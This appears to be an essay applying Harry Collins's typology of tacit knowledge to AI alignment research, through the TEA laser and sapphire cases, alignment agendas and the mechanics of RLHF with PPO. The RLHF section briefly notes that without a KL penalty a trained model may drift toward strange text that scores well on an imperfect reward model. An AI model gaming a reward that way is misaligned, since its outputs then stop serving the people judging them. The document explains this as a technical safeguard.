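# Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge in AI alignment research

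## What is tacit knowledge, and how was it found in laboratories?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone uses but has not stated, or cannot state, in words, code or any other record. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that a record alone can pass on, if the reader is equipped to use it. The distinction comes from mid-twentieth-century philosophy. Sociologists later used it in laboratories to study why some scientists could do an experiment that others who had read the same papers could not. A similar question arises in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as intended, because its researchers know things that their published papers and code leave out. Whether anyone could write those things down depends on why they are unwritten. The sociologist Harry Collins uses that reason to sort tacit knowledge into three kinds: relational, somatic and collective.

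### Polanyi and Ryle

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually cannot say how. Polanyi also described the physics of balancing a bicycle. To correct an imbalance of angle α at speed v, the rider must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. At twice the speed, the same imbalance requires a curve four times as wide. Cyclists don't need to know this formula, and nobody could ride by calculating it on the way.

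Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that Polanyi's slogan, "we can know more than we can tell", is ambiguous. It could mean that we cannot tell everything at once, although we could put each piece into words, or that some pieces can never be put into words. The difference matters, and the same ambiguity arises in the laboratory studies.

In a 1945 paper to the Aristotelian Society in London, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. He attacked the view that intelligent action always begins with consulting a proposition about how to act. Consulting a proposition is itself something that people do well or badly, and if doing it well required consulting a further proposition, the chain would never end. Ryle borrowed an illustration from Lewis Carroll in which a pupil accepts the premises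 of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. Giving him the rule of inference as another premise does not help. Ryle's point differs from Polanyi's. Someone who has a skill may also be able to describe what he does, but the description is no substitute for the skill in a person who lacks it.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) also discussed Carroll's puzzle and concluded that all knowledge, even the purest, consists partly of tacit rules that may be impossible to formulate in principle. For example, a pupil learning algebra must already know that "x" means the same in chalk as in print, whatever the day of the week, and no list of such rules would ever be complete.

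### The TEA laser

As a master's student in sociology in 1970, Collins looked for a dissertation topic in the science laboratories of the University of Essex. He recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that he met physicists there who were trying to build a new kind of laser. He thought he would be studying the transmission of information. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he says he had never heard of Polanyi until a journal referee told him that he was writing about tacit knowledge.

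The device was the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. In the late 1960s physicists needed gas at higher pressure to get more power from gas lasers. An electric discharge has to pump the gas evenly, but at high pressure it tends to break down into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by using pulses too short for an arc to build up, and sent them across the axis of the laser to keep the voltage manageable. The laboratory first operated such a laser early in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

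In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser. He asked each for the names of others, then checked the list against a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, a set of grant applications and a search of the literature. These checks turned up no others. He interviewed members of the laboratories in depth, and later did the same at five laboratories in North America. (According to Thornton's summary, which draws on a later book by Collins, he visited six of the seven.) The laser suited his purpose because success was unmistakable, since a working one produced an infrared beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke.

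Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several people had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had exchanged staff with it. Two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device failed. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins described the knowledge as invisible and capricious. A scientist could not tell whether he had it until he tried to build the laser, and one teacher and learner might succeed where a similar pair failed.

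Some of this was ordinary secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other physicists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which kept information from visitors who did not know what to ask. But the people with working lasers often did not know what made them work. One developer had four conflicting theories of how the device worked. A source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one group found impossible. Meanwhile, another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

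The neatest example is the "top lead", the wire that runs from a large capacitor to the upper electrode. This example does not appear in the 1974 paper, and Collins explained it most clearly in his interview with Physics Today. Every wire has some inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current, and a longer wire has more of it. With a voltage V across an inductance L, the current rises at the rate V/L, so a long lead slows down a pulse that must be very fast. A builder who worked from a circuit diagram, where a line stands for a wire of any length, naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long, and the laser would not lase. A builder who had seen a working laser copied its complicated metal frame, which held the capacitor close to the electrode, and so got a short lead, often without knowing that the length mattered.

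Thornton doubts that this is a case of tacit knowledge. If no one knew about the lead, then no one had knowledge of it, and the short lead was simply copied along with everything else. Collins dismisses this kind of objection. He holds that knowing something means being able to do it, so a person who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride even if he doesn't know how he does it. The disagreement is partly about what counts as knowledge, but it also matters in practice. A good interviewer can draw out a fact that an expert knows but has never thought to mention. If the expert has only copied a frame that works, someone has to work out the physics before there is such a fact to report.

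### The sapphire crystals

Competition between laboratories complicates the laser case, but it matters less in a second case, which Collins observed partly at first hand at Glasgow University and described in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). The physicists there wanted to measure the quality factor, Q, of sapphire, which indicates how slowly a crystal stops ringing after it is set vibrating. The standard formula is Q = πfτ, where f is the frequency and τ is the time in which the vibration falls to about 37 per cent of its starting size. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature. At 40,000 vibrations a second, roughly the frequency of the crystals in the study, that gives a τ of a little under an hour. (Collins gives ringdown times of tens of years, apparently because he reads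 Q as a number of seconds.) The designers of gravitational-wave detectors cared about the result because a mirror with a high Q rings with a very pure tone, which keeps its own noise away from the signals they are looking for.

Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, and all got far lower values until the summer of 1999. The procedure sounds simple. The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, pumps out the air, sets the crystal ringing with an electric field and uses a laser to watch the vibration die away. Any energy that escapes into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes Q look lower than it is. Mistakes therefore tend to lower the result, which made the high Russian figures more credible. But western physicists could not rule out that the Russians had special crystals developed for military use, and because of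 the Cold War, they had few personal ties to help them judge the group.

In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, and shortly afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow team tried twenty different suspensions over three weeks but failed again. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and reported that the crystal was not as good as he had said. That reply might have ended his credibility in another field, but the Glasgow leader still trusted him because he had sat beside him at the apparatus and seen his small adjustments improve the readings. Checkhov returned the next summer, and after another week the team measured a high Q, followed by a similar one on an American-grown crystal. A Glasgow physicist then repeated the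 measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, which showed that the Glasgow team had acquired the skill.

Some of Checkhov's techniques were easy to state once the Glasgow team had seen them. The team had been pumping for two and a half hours before each run. He halved that and accepted a worse vacuum, since he could learn most of what he needed at higher pressure. He hung the crystal on a very short thread, which made the thread less likely to vibrate in sympathy and drain energy. He used fine Chinese silk instead of the steel piano wire they had used. The team also learned what they called patience. They had tended to believe a value if they got it in several runs in one morning, whereas he would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts.

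The right amount of grease was harder to describe. The Moscow group's book mentions that a fatty film, such as pork fat, matters where the thread touches the crystal, but it does not give an amount, and the experimenters had no vocabulary for one. The crystal wobbled if there was too much grease, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow team also began using skin grease and found that some people's skin worked and other people's did not, so they recorded in their notebook whose grease was on which thread. After one disappointing run, an experimenter told Collins that the band of grease had looked slightly thin. He could tell this from experience but could not explain it much further.

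### Could anyone have written it down?

In both cases the existing record was insufficient, and people who had done the work supplied what was missing. A better record might have been enough. Laboratories usually succeeded through contact with such people, but apparently not always. Collins conceded in 1974 that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without even reading about it, and in July 1999 an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had replicated the Russian sapphire results independently, with a tungsten wire.

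Much of the missing knowledge could plainly have been written down. "Keep the top lead short" is a five-word instruction. But a new experiment has an indefinite number of features that might matter, and the writer has to know which to mention. The Moscow book even contained a drawing of a crystal on a very short suspension, but Collins remarks that a reader could easily have taken it for a schematic. Collins himself has moved some way from the view that the rules may be impossible to formulate in principle. By 2010, in an article quoted in the blog post *Harry Collins in the New Scientist* (2010), he was using the top lead to illustrate knowledge where any single piece could be made explicit, but never all of it at once. He has also said that much of what the laser builders knew was tacit for no deep reason.

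The grease and the patience are less clear cases. Collins classed knowing the right amount of grease partly as knowledge that one person can show another but cannot describe. A laboratory might be able to weigh the film of grease, but nobody in the study seems to have tested whether the number would help someone who had never seen it applied. For patience, Collins himself proposed that authors state in their papers how many runs the first success took and how many a practised experimenter still needs, so that a newcomer knows how long to persist.

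The studies do not include a trial with a very full written record and no personal contact. One nearly took place after a journal printed, by 1974, an unusually detailed guide to building a TEA laser, with scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to follow the guide, but its members first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were right. Collins published before the outcome was known. *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins* (Pinch, 2013) questions more generally what Collins's examples can support. Collins acknowledged that he had picked a field that suited his thesis because it was new and experimental. Surveys suggested that theoreticians were not conscious of learning much outside formal channels. Collins answered that people may fail to notice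 an important source. That is true, but his claim about theoretical science then rests more on philosophy than on observation.

### Four alignment agendas

That gap matters for alignment, which has both experimental and theoretical branches. An alignment agenda is a line of research with its own problems, methods and standards of progress. Four agendas cover much of the range.

Post-training turns a pretrained language model, which has learned to continue text, into an assistant. Developers train the model on example answers, then on feedback from people or other AI systems about which of its answers are better. The work is largely experimental, in that a team chooses data, trains the model and studies the result.

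Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. They may look for a pattern of activity that seems to correspond to a concept, then alter it and check whether the behaviour changes as their explanation predicts.

Debate is a way to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check. Two systems argue, and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides between them. Advocates of debate hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose, and they study this with proofs and experiments.

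Agent foundations is theoretical research on what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Standard theories tend to treat the agent as outside its world, with a complete model of it, which an agent inside the world doesn't have. The results are mostly definitions, theorems and arguments, and no physical effect in a laboratory shows when one of them is right.

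## How do relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge differ?

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge by what keeps each from being written down. Relational tacit knowledge stays unwritten because of how people happen to deal with one another, and somatic tacit knowledge because of how human bodies and brains work. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it only by taking part in that society.

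Collins recalled in his 2011 response to reviewers that he had expected to draft the book in four weeks, but it took him two years. He found that he could not say what makes knowledge tacit until he had worked out what makes it explicit, which as far as he could see nobody had tried to do. The first half of the book is about what makes knowledge explicit.

### Strings

Collins starts his account of explicit knowledge with what he calls strings, a simpler idea than the usual one of knowledge that someone can put into words. A string is any physical thing with a pattern in it, such as ink on a page, sound waves or the marks that the sea leaves on a beach. He wanted a word so general that it meant almost nothing, because "symbol" and "icon" already suggest that somebody means something by the mark. Starting with meaningful marks would have made his account of how marks convey knowledge circular.

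Until someone interprets a string, it has only physical effects. A computer can turn a pattern in its memory into sounds or a picture, and the same pattern always gives the same result. Collins calls this transformation. Translating between languages is different because a translator has to understand the text and may lose or change some of its meaning. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a science education specialist's review of Collins's book, Taber (2013) stresses that, on this view, a book on its own contains no knowledge. For Collins, the knowledge is the book together with a person who can read it.

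Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, also explains the difference between digital and analogue strings. Anyone can in theory break a digital string into explicit steps without losing information. An analogue string, such as a photograph, works partly through its physical properties, and people need some social knowledge to read it one way rather than another. Henry takes Collins to mean that knowledge is wholly explicit only if a digital string can carry it. Collins says that some strings "afford" one interpretation more readily than others, but he admits that he uses this word to cover something he does not understand.

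### Four ways to make something explicit

Collins distinguishes four senses in which people make something explicit: elaboration, transformation, mechanization and explanation. Typing, one of his examples, can illustrate all four.

Elaboration means using a longer string when a shorter one fails. If "rest your fingers on the middle row" leaves a beginner puzzled, the teacher can add which finger goes on which key. Transformation means changing the physical form of the string to make it work better, as when the teacher replaces a list of key positions with a large diagram. Mechanization means building a machine that does the job. Collins describes one that scans clean print, turns it into editable text and types it out again at least as fast as a person. Explanation means giving a scientific account of how the thing works. For typing, this would cover the nerves and muscles that move a finger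 to the right key.

Collins defended including mechanization in the list, even though a typing machine doesn't tell anybody anything. He argued that no one would build a machine they couldn't use and interpret, so a machine, like a text, is something people can make sense of. He was less sure of the list as a whole. He had assembled it by hard labour and would have liked a theory explaining why there are four senses rather than three or five. He had no such doubts about the three kinds of tacit knowledge.

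Whether anyone could make a skill explicit can depend on which of the four senses is meant. For example, a typing teacher can show a beginner where to put her fingers without explaining how the nerves work, and a physiologist's explanation of the nerves may not help the beginner type.

### The three obstacles

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words with more effort, at least a piece at a time. It stays tacit for incidental reasons. They may be keeping a secret, for instance, or may not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Henry, a physician, gives the example of a doctor who is running late and doesn't notice that his patient is annoyed. The doctor could have noticed if he had paid attention, or the patient could have told him.

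People may be unable to put somatic tacit knowledge into words even when they have the willingness and time to try. Henry imagines a rash that comes and goes with slight changes in body temperature and in the concentration of antibodies in the blood. The patient cannot say exactly when it started, because she can barely sense the temperature changes and cannot sense the antibodies at all. Doctors might still build a machine to measure both and even find an equation that predicts the rash.

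Collins counts both relational and somatic knowledge as explicable in principle. *Troubling the Tacit* (Amidon, 2022), a review essay for researchers who study writing, says instead that somatic knowledge cannot be made explicit. Amidon is right about elaboration, since making the instructions longer will not give a learner a bodily skill. But scientists may be able to explain the skill, and engineers may be able to build a machine that has it.

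Collective tacit knowledge is harder to define. Collins's main example is language. No single speaker decides what a word means, and usage keeps changing, so an emigrant who comes home after thirty years may sound old-fashioned. She could have kept up only by continuing to talk with people at home. In Henry's medical case, using a chart to diagnose a rash depends on the patient having thought the rash bad enough to see a doctor, and what counts as bad enough varies between cultures. It also depends on the doctor being able to tell a rash from a bruise or a burn, and so pick the right chart.

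Collins calls the three kinds weak, medium and strong, according to how hard they are to make explicit. Making relational knowledge explicit takes only more effort, while somatic knowledge requires science or engineering. Collective knowledge cannot be made explicit "as far as we can foresee", by which Collins means that incremental progress from current knowledge will not be enough. He allows that some genius may explain social life tomorrow. The labels do not rank how useful the knowledge is or how hard it is to acquire. Most outsiders will never learn a well-guarded trade secret, which is weak tacit knowledge, but millions of children have learned to balance on a bicycle, which is medium.

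Learners cannot tell the three kinds apart by how they feel, because all three seem to require time with someone who already has the knowledge. They also usually occur together. Collins thinks this is why nobody had separated them before, and says his own earlier writings mixed them up.

Henry applied the categories to his own study, in which he and his colleagues filmed doctors and patients during routine visits, then used the film to interview them about their thoughts and actions. Most of the comments concerned things people had failed to notice during the visit, which makes them relational. A few doctors said that they adjusted their tone of voice, which patients rarely mentioned, perhaps because a person who is talking and trying to remember symptoms cannot also listen for tone. Henry suggests that Collins might call this somatic. One patient liked her doctor because he was kinder than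 her last one, a judgement that depends on collective knowledge of what counts as kindness in a doctor. Henry had mostly finished the study before he read Collins's book, so he did not design it to test the categories. Interviews also bring out what people can be prompted to say, which favours relational knowledge.

### Riding a bicycle

A cyclist needs somatic knowledge to balance and collective knowledge to ride in traffic. Polanyi's formula for balancing comes from simple mechanics. When a bicycle leans at a small angle α (in radians), gravity tips it further over with an effect proportional to gα, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Steering into a curve of radius r at speed v pushes it back up with an effect proportional to v²/r. The two cancel when

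r = v²/(gα).

At 5 metres a second and a lean of 0.1 radians, or about six degrees, the turning radius r is roughly 25 metres. On a bicycle with wheels one metre apart, that means turning the front wheel by a little over two degrees. A robot could measure its speed and lean, calculate the radius, steer into a slightly tighter turn to come upright, and repeat this many times a second.

People cannot ride a bicycle by following rules because they calculate too slowly. Collins uses the example of cycling on the Moon to show that this limit depends on human bodies and their circumstances. If a bicycle's centre of mass is one metre above the ground and nobody steers, its lean grows nearly threefold every 0.32 seconds on Earth. Lunar gravity is about a sixth as strong, so the same growth would take 0.79 seconds. A rider would have about two and a half times as long to think, and might have some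 chance of steering by rule.

Collins says that people learn to ride a bicycle through demonstration, guidance and contact with riders. Taber doubts that contact matters so much. He thinks a child learns to balance mainly by wobbling, falling and finding out what works, and that a parent's advice only spares her a few injuries. Collins concedes that someone must have first learned to ride without a teacher, but he treats this as an exception. Taber's argument is stronger. If a learner can get the skill from practice and feedback from her own body, a teacher is helpful but not necessary, so needing a teacher is a poor test of whether knowledge is somatic.

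A cyclist riding to work has to balance, but she also has to judge whether a driver who slows down is giving way, how much of the lane she may take, and which official rules everybody ignores. Collins makes the same point about cars in a passage that Amidon quotes. Changing gear is much the same in every country, but traffic differs. He criticises Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's well-known five-stage model of how drivers become expert because it treats traffic as one more thing like the sound of the engine. A traffic code covers part of what the cyclist needs. But she also has to know when local people depart from the code, and a list of those occasions would need further rules about how to apply the list.

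Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, so the example is less convincing than it was in 2010. But the taxis do not show that anyone has written down the local customs, because developers train them partly on recordings of traffic, and nobody can simply read a list of customs out of the trained network. The balancing robot's engineers programmed a formula they understood, so they could explain the skill as well as mechanize it. Developers whose machine learns from examples can mechanize a skill without being able to explain it.

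### Mimeomorphic and polimorphic actions

Collins's argument that collective knowledge is hard for machines to acquire depends on a distinction between two types of action, which *The Shape of Actions* (Collins and Kusch, 1999) develops. Mimeomorphic actions, the first type, are actions that people try, or are content, to perform the same way whenever the situation is similar, so copying the movements is enough to reproduce the action. Examples include a military salute and a golf swing, from which golfers try to remove all variation.

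All other actions are polimorphic. The right movements for them change with the social context, and the same movements can amount to different actions. Greeting a colleague is one example. Someone who said "Good morning, how are you?" to her every five minutes, in the same tone, would make the same movements each time, but after the second or third time he would no longer be greeting her. According to DevelopSense, a blog about software testing, the spelling with an "i" is a pun that combines the Greek *polys*, "many", with *polis*, "city", because these actions vary and are rooted in social life.

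On this argument, a machine can take over a mimeomorphic action if engineers can specify the movements. A polimorphic action cannot be reduced to a fixed set of movements, so the machine would have to recognise what the context requires. People learn to do that by growing up or working in a society, which machines have not done. Engineers therefore cannot mechanise polimorphic actions, and since nobody can fully describe them either, the knowledge needed to perform them stays tacit.

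Engineers' failure to automate a skill is weak evidence that the skill is collective. In *Ways of Going On*, a paper about medical skill, Collins and two colleagues warn that some mimeomorphic actions are also beyond machines, simply because they are physically complicated. A single trade can also involve more than one kind of tacit knowledge. Collins finds that a machine could do much of a master baker's work, but could not judge how far a loaf may fall short of perfect and still be acceptable.

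The weakest step in the argument is from "people learn this in society" to "engineers cannot build it into a machine". Taber points out that if people pick up cues about what a situation requires, someone could in principle identify the cues and program them. Collins replies, in effect, that the knowledge is not in any individual to begin with. He compares a society's brains, linked by speech, to the neurons in one large brain, and calls the individual a parasite on what the collective knows. Taber finds this unconvincing. People have to interpret each other's words, unlike neurons, which pass signals to each other directly. Nor is an individual separate from society in the way a parasite is separate from its host, since a society consists of its members. The social theorist Stephen Turner also argues, in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), that an account of tacit knowledge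 can do without the collective part.

Collins claims that collective tacit knowledge is located in the community rather than in its individual members, and that people acquire it by taking part in the community. The first claim is much harder to defend than the second. A newcomer may have to join a community to learn what it currently accepts, even if all the knowledge is in its members' heads. This is enough to separate collective knowledge from relational and somatic knowledge, but it does not show that no machine could ever acquire it.

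### Does Collins classify knowledge, or tasks?

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton's contribution to a 2013 special issue of *Philosophia Scientiæ* on Collins's work, argues that Collins has lost sight of knowledge altogether. In typing, for example, one could say that an expert who finds the keys without thinking has tacit knowledge, a beginner who has to look for each key has explicit knowledge, and a machine has none. Collins pays little attention to these differences because he focuses on the task they all perform. He writes that the limits on how people type have "nothing to do with the task as a task".

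Thornton thinks this leads to odd results. When Collins observed that a robot might ride a bicycle by Polanyi's formula, he concluded that this aspect of riding was "not quite so tacit after all". But a robot's ability in a laboratory doesn't change what a cyclist in Cardiff knows. Thornton calls the robot's supposed effect on the cyclist's knowledge "action at a distance" and attributes it to Collins's idea of strings. If a string is any patterned piece of matter, every cause and effect is a transformation of strings. If transforming strings is a way of making things explicit, it is hard to see what could remain tacit. Thornton thinks it would be simpler to contrast tacit knowledge with what people can say in a language they share.

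Collins had already addressed some of this in 2011, in answer to other reviewers. He wanted to study knowledge as a kind of stuff that passes between people, and he thought human experience was a poor guide to it. He conceded that he also believed only humans know things, and that he had not yet reconciled the two claims. He saw no puzzle in the same knowledge being tacit at one time and explicit at another. In his view, while knowledge is tacit, its being tacit affects how people can pass it on.

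The same answer would work for different people as well as different times. Balancing can be tacit for the cyclist and explicit for the engineer, so Thornton is right that the robot doesn't make the cyclist's knowledge less tacit. The robot is still relevant to whether a skill can be written down, because it shows that a sufficient set of instructions exists for at least one reader, a machine with quick sensors and motors. It doesn't show that a person could learn from them. Two years before Thornton, Henry had come to a similar view, that whether knowledge is tacit depends on how it functions for the people who rely on it. Collins's three obstacles are still valid despite the criticism, as long as whoever uses them specifies who or what the instructions are for.

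### Is relational knowledge tacit for anyone?

In *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, Soler and Zwart (2013) accept Collins's three categories but want to correct problems with them. They question the definition and name of the relational kind, and find that it fits badly with the other two. They also find that all three categories can be interpreted in more than one way.

In Taber's simple version of the difficulty, a physicist knows a trick and does not tell a visitor. The physicist could put the trick into words at any moment, so his knowledge of it is explicit. The visitor does not know it at all, so the trick is not tacit knowledge for either of them. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, likewise finds that relational knowledge exposes ambiguities in the line between tacit and explicit knowledge.

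Collins defends including relational knowledge on the grounds that, until somebody states the trick, the visitor has to deal with the person who knows it, as with the other kinds. This was true of much of what the builders of the TEA laser knew. Relational knowledge therefore belongs in a study of how knowledge passes between people, but the category differs in kind from the other two. "Somatic" and "collective" describe the knowledge itself, while "relational" describes the dealings between two people, which can go wrong over knowledge of any sort. For example, a craftsman may keep secret that he has a certain knack, and the knack itself may be somatic. Revealing the secret removes the relational obstacle but leaves the somatic one. It therefore makes sense to remove the relational obstacles first and see what remains.

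Soler and Zwart also say that knowledge may move between some of the categories over time, a possibility they say Collins did not consider. They add that there may be individual, intellectual tacit knowledge, which seems to fit none of the three categories. A mathematician's sense that a proof is going to fail might be an example. She is not hiding it, it is not a bodily skill in the ordinary sense, and she may be the only person who has it. One could call it somatic, because Collins includes the brain under that heading, but the heading would then cover very different things.

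They advise stating for whom and when something is tacit or explicit, and in which of the four senses. Collins already accepts the "when", since he remarks that knowledge is tacit while it is tacit. In *Refining the Tacit* (2013), the closing article of the special issue, he said he was not a professional philosopher and named the later Wittgenstein as his model. This helps explain why he cares more about what people can do with knowledge than about how it is held in their minds.

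### How to classify an item

With these repairs, anyone can sort a piece of unwritten knowledge by asking the following questions in order.

1. Who has it, who lacks it, and when? What can the first person do that the second cannot? If the first has only copied something that works, as some laser builders copied the short lead, someone must first find out why it works.
2. Suppose the person who has it were willing, had plenty of time and faced a good interviewer. Could she write instructions that a properly equipped newcomer could follow? If so, the knowledge is relational.
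3. If instructions are not enough, could the newcomer get it by practising alone, with some way to tell whether he was succeeding? If so, it is somatic. A working machine or a scientific explanation would support this answer, but the lack of one would not refute it.
4. Does success depend on what a community accepts at the time, so that the newcomer has to take part in order to learn it and keep up with it? If so, it is collective.
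5. What would help this newcomer most: a longer text, a record in another form, a machine or an explanation?

Most items of tacit knowledge combine more than one type, so it is best to split them and classify each part separately. An item that fits none of the three types may be individual, intellectual knowledge.

Answering the second question takes patience, because people often cannot explain what they do when first asked. Amidon filmed firefighters searching a building in a training exercise. On the silent film, they kept stopping for 5 to 30 seconds. They could not say why, and they remembered moving the whole time. When Amidon added the sound, he saw that they had stopped whenever their commander came on the radio. The crew then explained that they could not hear the commander over the noise of their own work. An interviewer who had given up after the first meeting might have attributed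 the pauses to bodily habit.

Researchers in any experimental field, including those who train AI models, have to decide which runs to throw away. The physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by timing charged drops of oil as they fell under gravity and rose in an electric field. He left out many runs and, according to Taber, gave no substantive reasons.

Millikan believed that he could tell a good run from a bad one, though a reader of his paper could not. It is less certain that he really could. Taber thinks Millikan's judgment was right in hindsight, because his value is closer to the modern one than it would have been had he included the discarded runs. Historians have disputed how much difference those runs would have made. Taber also recalls that many laboratories at first reported reproducing cold fusion, then withdrew most of the claims, so trained scientists'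 instincts can be wrong.

If Millikan did know something, his knowledge probably had several parts. He could have written down that a draught had disturbed a drop or that a battery was failing, so that part would be relational. He may also have seen that a drop was moving oddly before he could say what was wrong. That part would be somatic, since a student might learn to do the same by timing a few hundred drops alone. Whether a physicist may leave out a run because of a feeling, without telling the reader, depends on what other physicists will accept, so that part is collective. A table of every run with the reason for each exclusion would supply the relational part, and film of good and bad drops might help the student learn the somatic part faster. For the collective part, she would have to find out what physicists now accept as a reason to discard a run, which a table from Millikan's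 time would not show.

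## Which unwritten knowledge in alignment research could be written down?

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't. Collins calls the category a ragbag and divides it into five kinds, according to why nobody has recorded the knowledge: concealed, ostensive, logistically demanding, subject to mismatched saliences, and unrecognized.

People keep concealed knowledge secret on purpose. Collins quotes a study of Japanese potters, whose apprentices learned not to ask questions and had to "steal" the master's secrets by watching him. Ostensive knowledge is what one person has to show another, because a full description would be too complicated to follow. Logistically demanding knowledge would take more work to record than the record is worth. Collins imagines an old warehouseman who can find any part in the store but could not list where everything is. His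 employer could replace him with numbered racks and a computer catalogue, but if he is reliable it may be cheaper to keep him.

Saliences are mismatched when a teacher wants to tell a learner everything but misjudges what he already knows, so she leaves out something trivial but essential. Knowledge is unrecognized when the teacher does not know that something she does matters. The top lead of the TEA laser shows how unrecognized knowledge can become explicit. Bob Harrison, a physicist whom Collins worked with, knew that the lead had to be short, but he made one that he thought was short and his laser did not work. A stranger could follow the rule only after physicists understood the role of inductance and could specify a length of eight inches or less.

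### Secrets

At least one alignment research group has openly declared a policy of concealment. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on agent foundations, explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* why it would share less of its research by default. Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone there explicitly decided to release them, according to the wording quoted in Axios's *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). MIRI worried that open publishing could speed progress towards a superintelligent machine that nobody could control. *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that the policy applied to MIRI's research overall.

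In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI reported limited progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said these directions had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep focusing mainly on them. MIRI did publish other theoretical work that year, including Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's Infra-Bayesianism.

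A result that MIRI wrote up and kept in a private file would not be tacit by Collins's reasoning. He counts laboratory secrets as tacit partly because they are unwritten and an observant visitor can pick them up, whereas a coded message is already explicit to anyone with the key. Knowledge of why a line of research failed is more likely to be tacit, since researchers rarely write full accounts of work they have abandoned. Outsiders could use that knowledge to avoid repeating the attempt. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls MIRI's secrecy understandable but complains that in some areas nobody really knew what its staff had tried or how it had turned out.

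Commercial laboratories have a more ordinary reason to conceal their post-training recipes, since competitors could use them. Their technical reports describe the methods but generally leave out the data, code and settings for their leading models. Some developers publish far more. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, releases the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, including versions from post-training. Even with a full release, a reader may not know which of the thousands of choices in the code matter. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in older work on learning from human feedback.

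### How a model learns from human feedback

In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a language model to summarise Reddit posts. In RLHF, a model learns by trial and error to produce text that people prefer. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in three steps.

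Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of what they want. For the Reddit task they had 116,722 posts with summaries written by people.

Next, models write summaries of the same post, and people choose the better of two. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model and learns to give each text a score. If two summaries have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is

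P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. Training minimises −log P for the summaries that people chose, which raises their scores relative to the rejected ones.

In the last step the fine-tuned model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model to earn a higher reward. The reward for a summary with score r is

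R = r − β × KL.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it had after the first step. Huang and colleagues set β, the weight of the penalty on this divergence, to 0.05. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so without the penalty the model may drift towards strange text that scores well.

The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers had introduced in 2017. Let ρ be the probability that the model now gives to a word, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the summary. Let A be how much better the result was than expected. PPO adjusts the model to increase the average of

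min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" means that any ρ outside the stated range counts as the nearest end of the range. With ε at 0.2, the model gets credit for making a word from a good summary up to 1.2 times as likely, but no more for going further. The aim is to stop it from changing too much in response to one batch of summaries. Many researchers believed that this clipping was why PPO worked so well.

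### What made PPO work?

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) tested that belief on simulated robots learning to hop and walk, rather than on language models. It compared PPO with its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits KL directly at each update but needs more computation.

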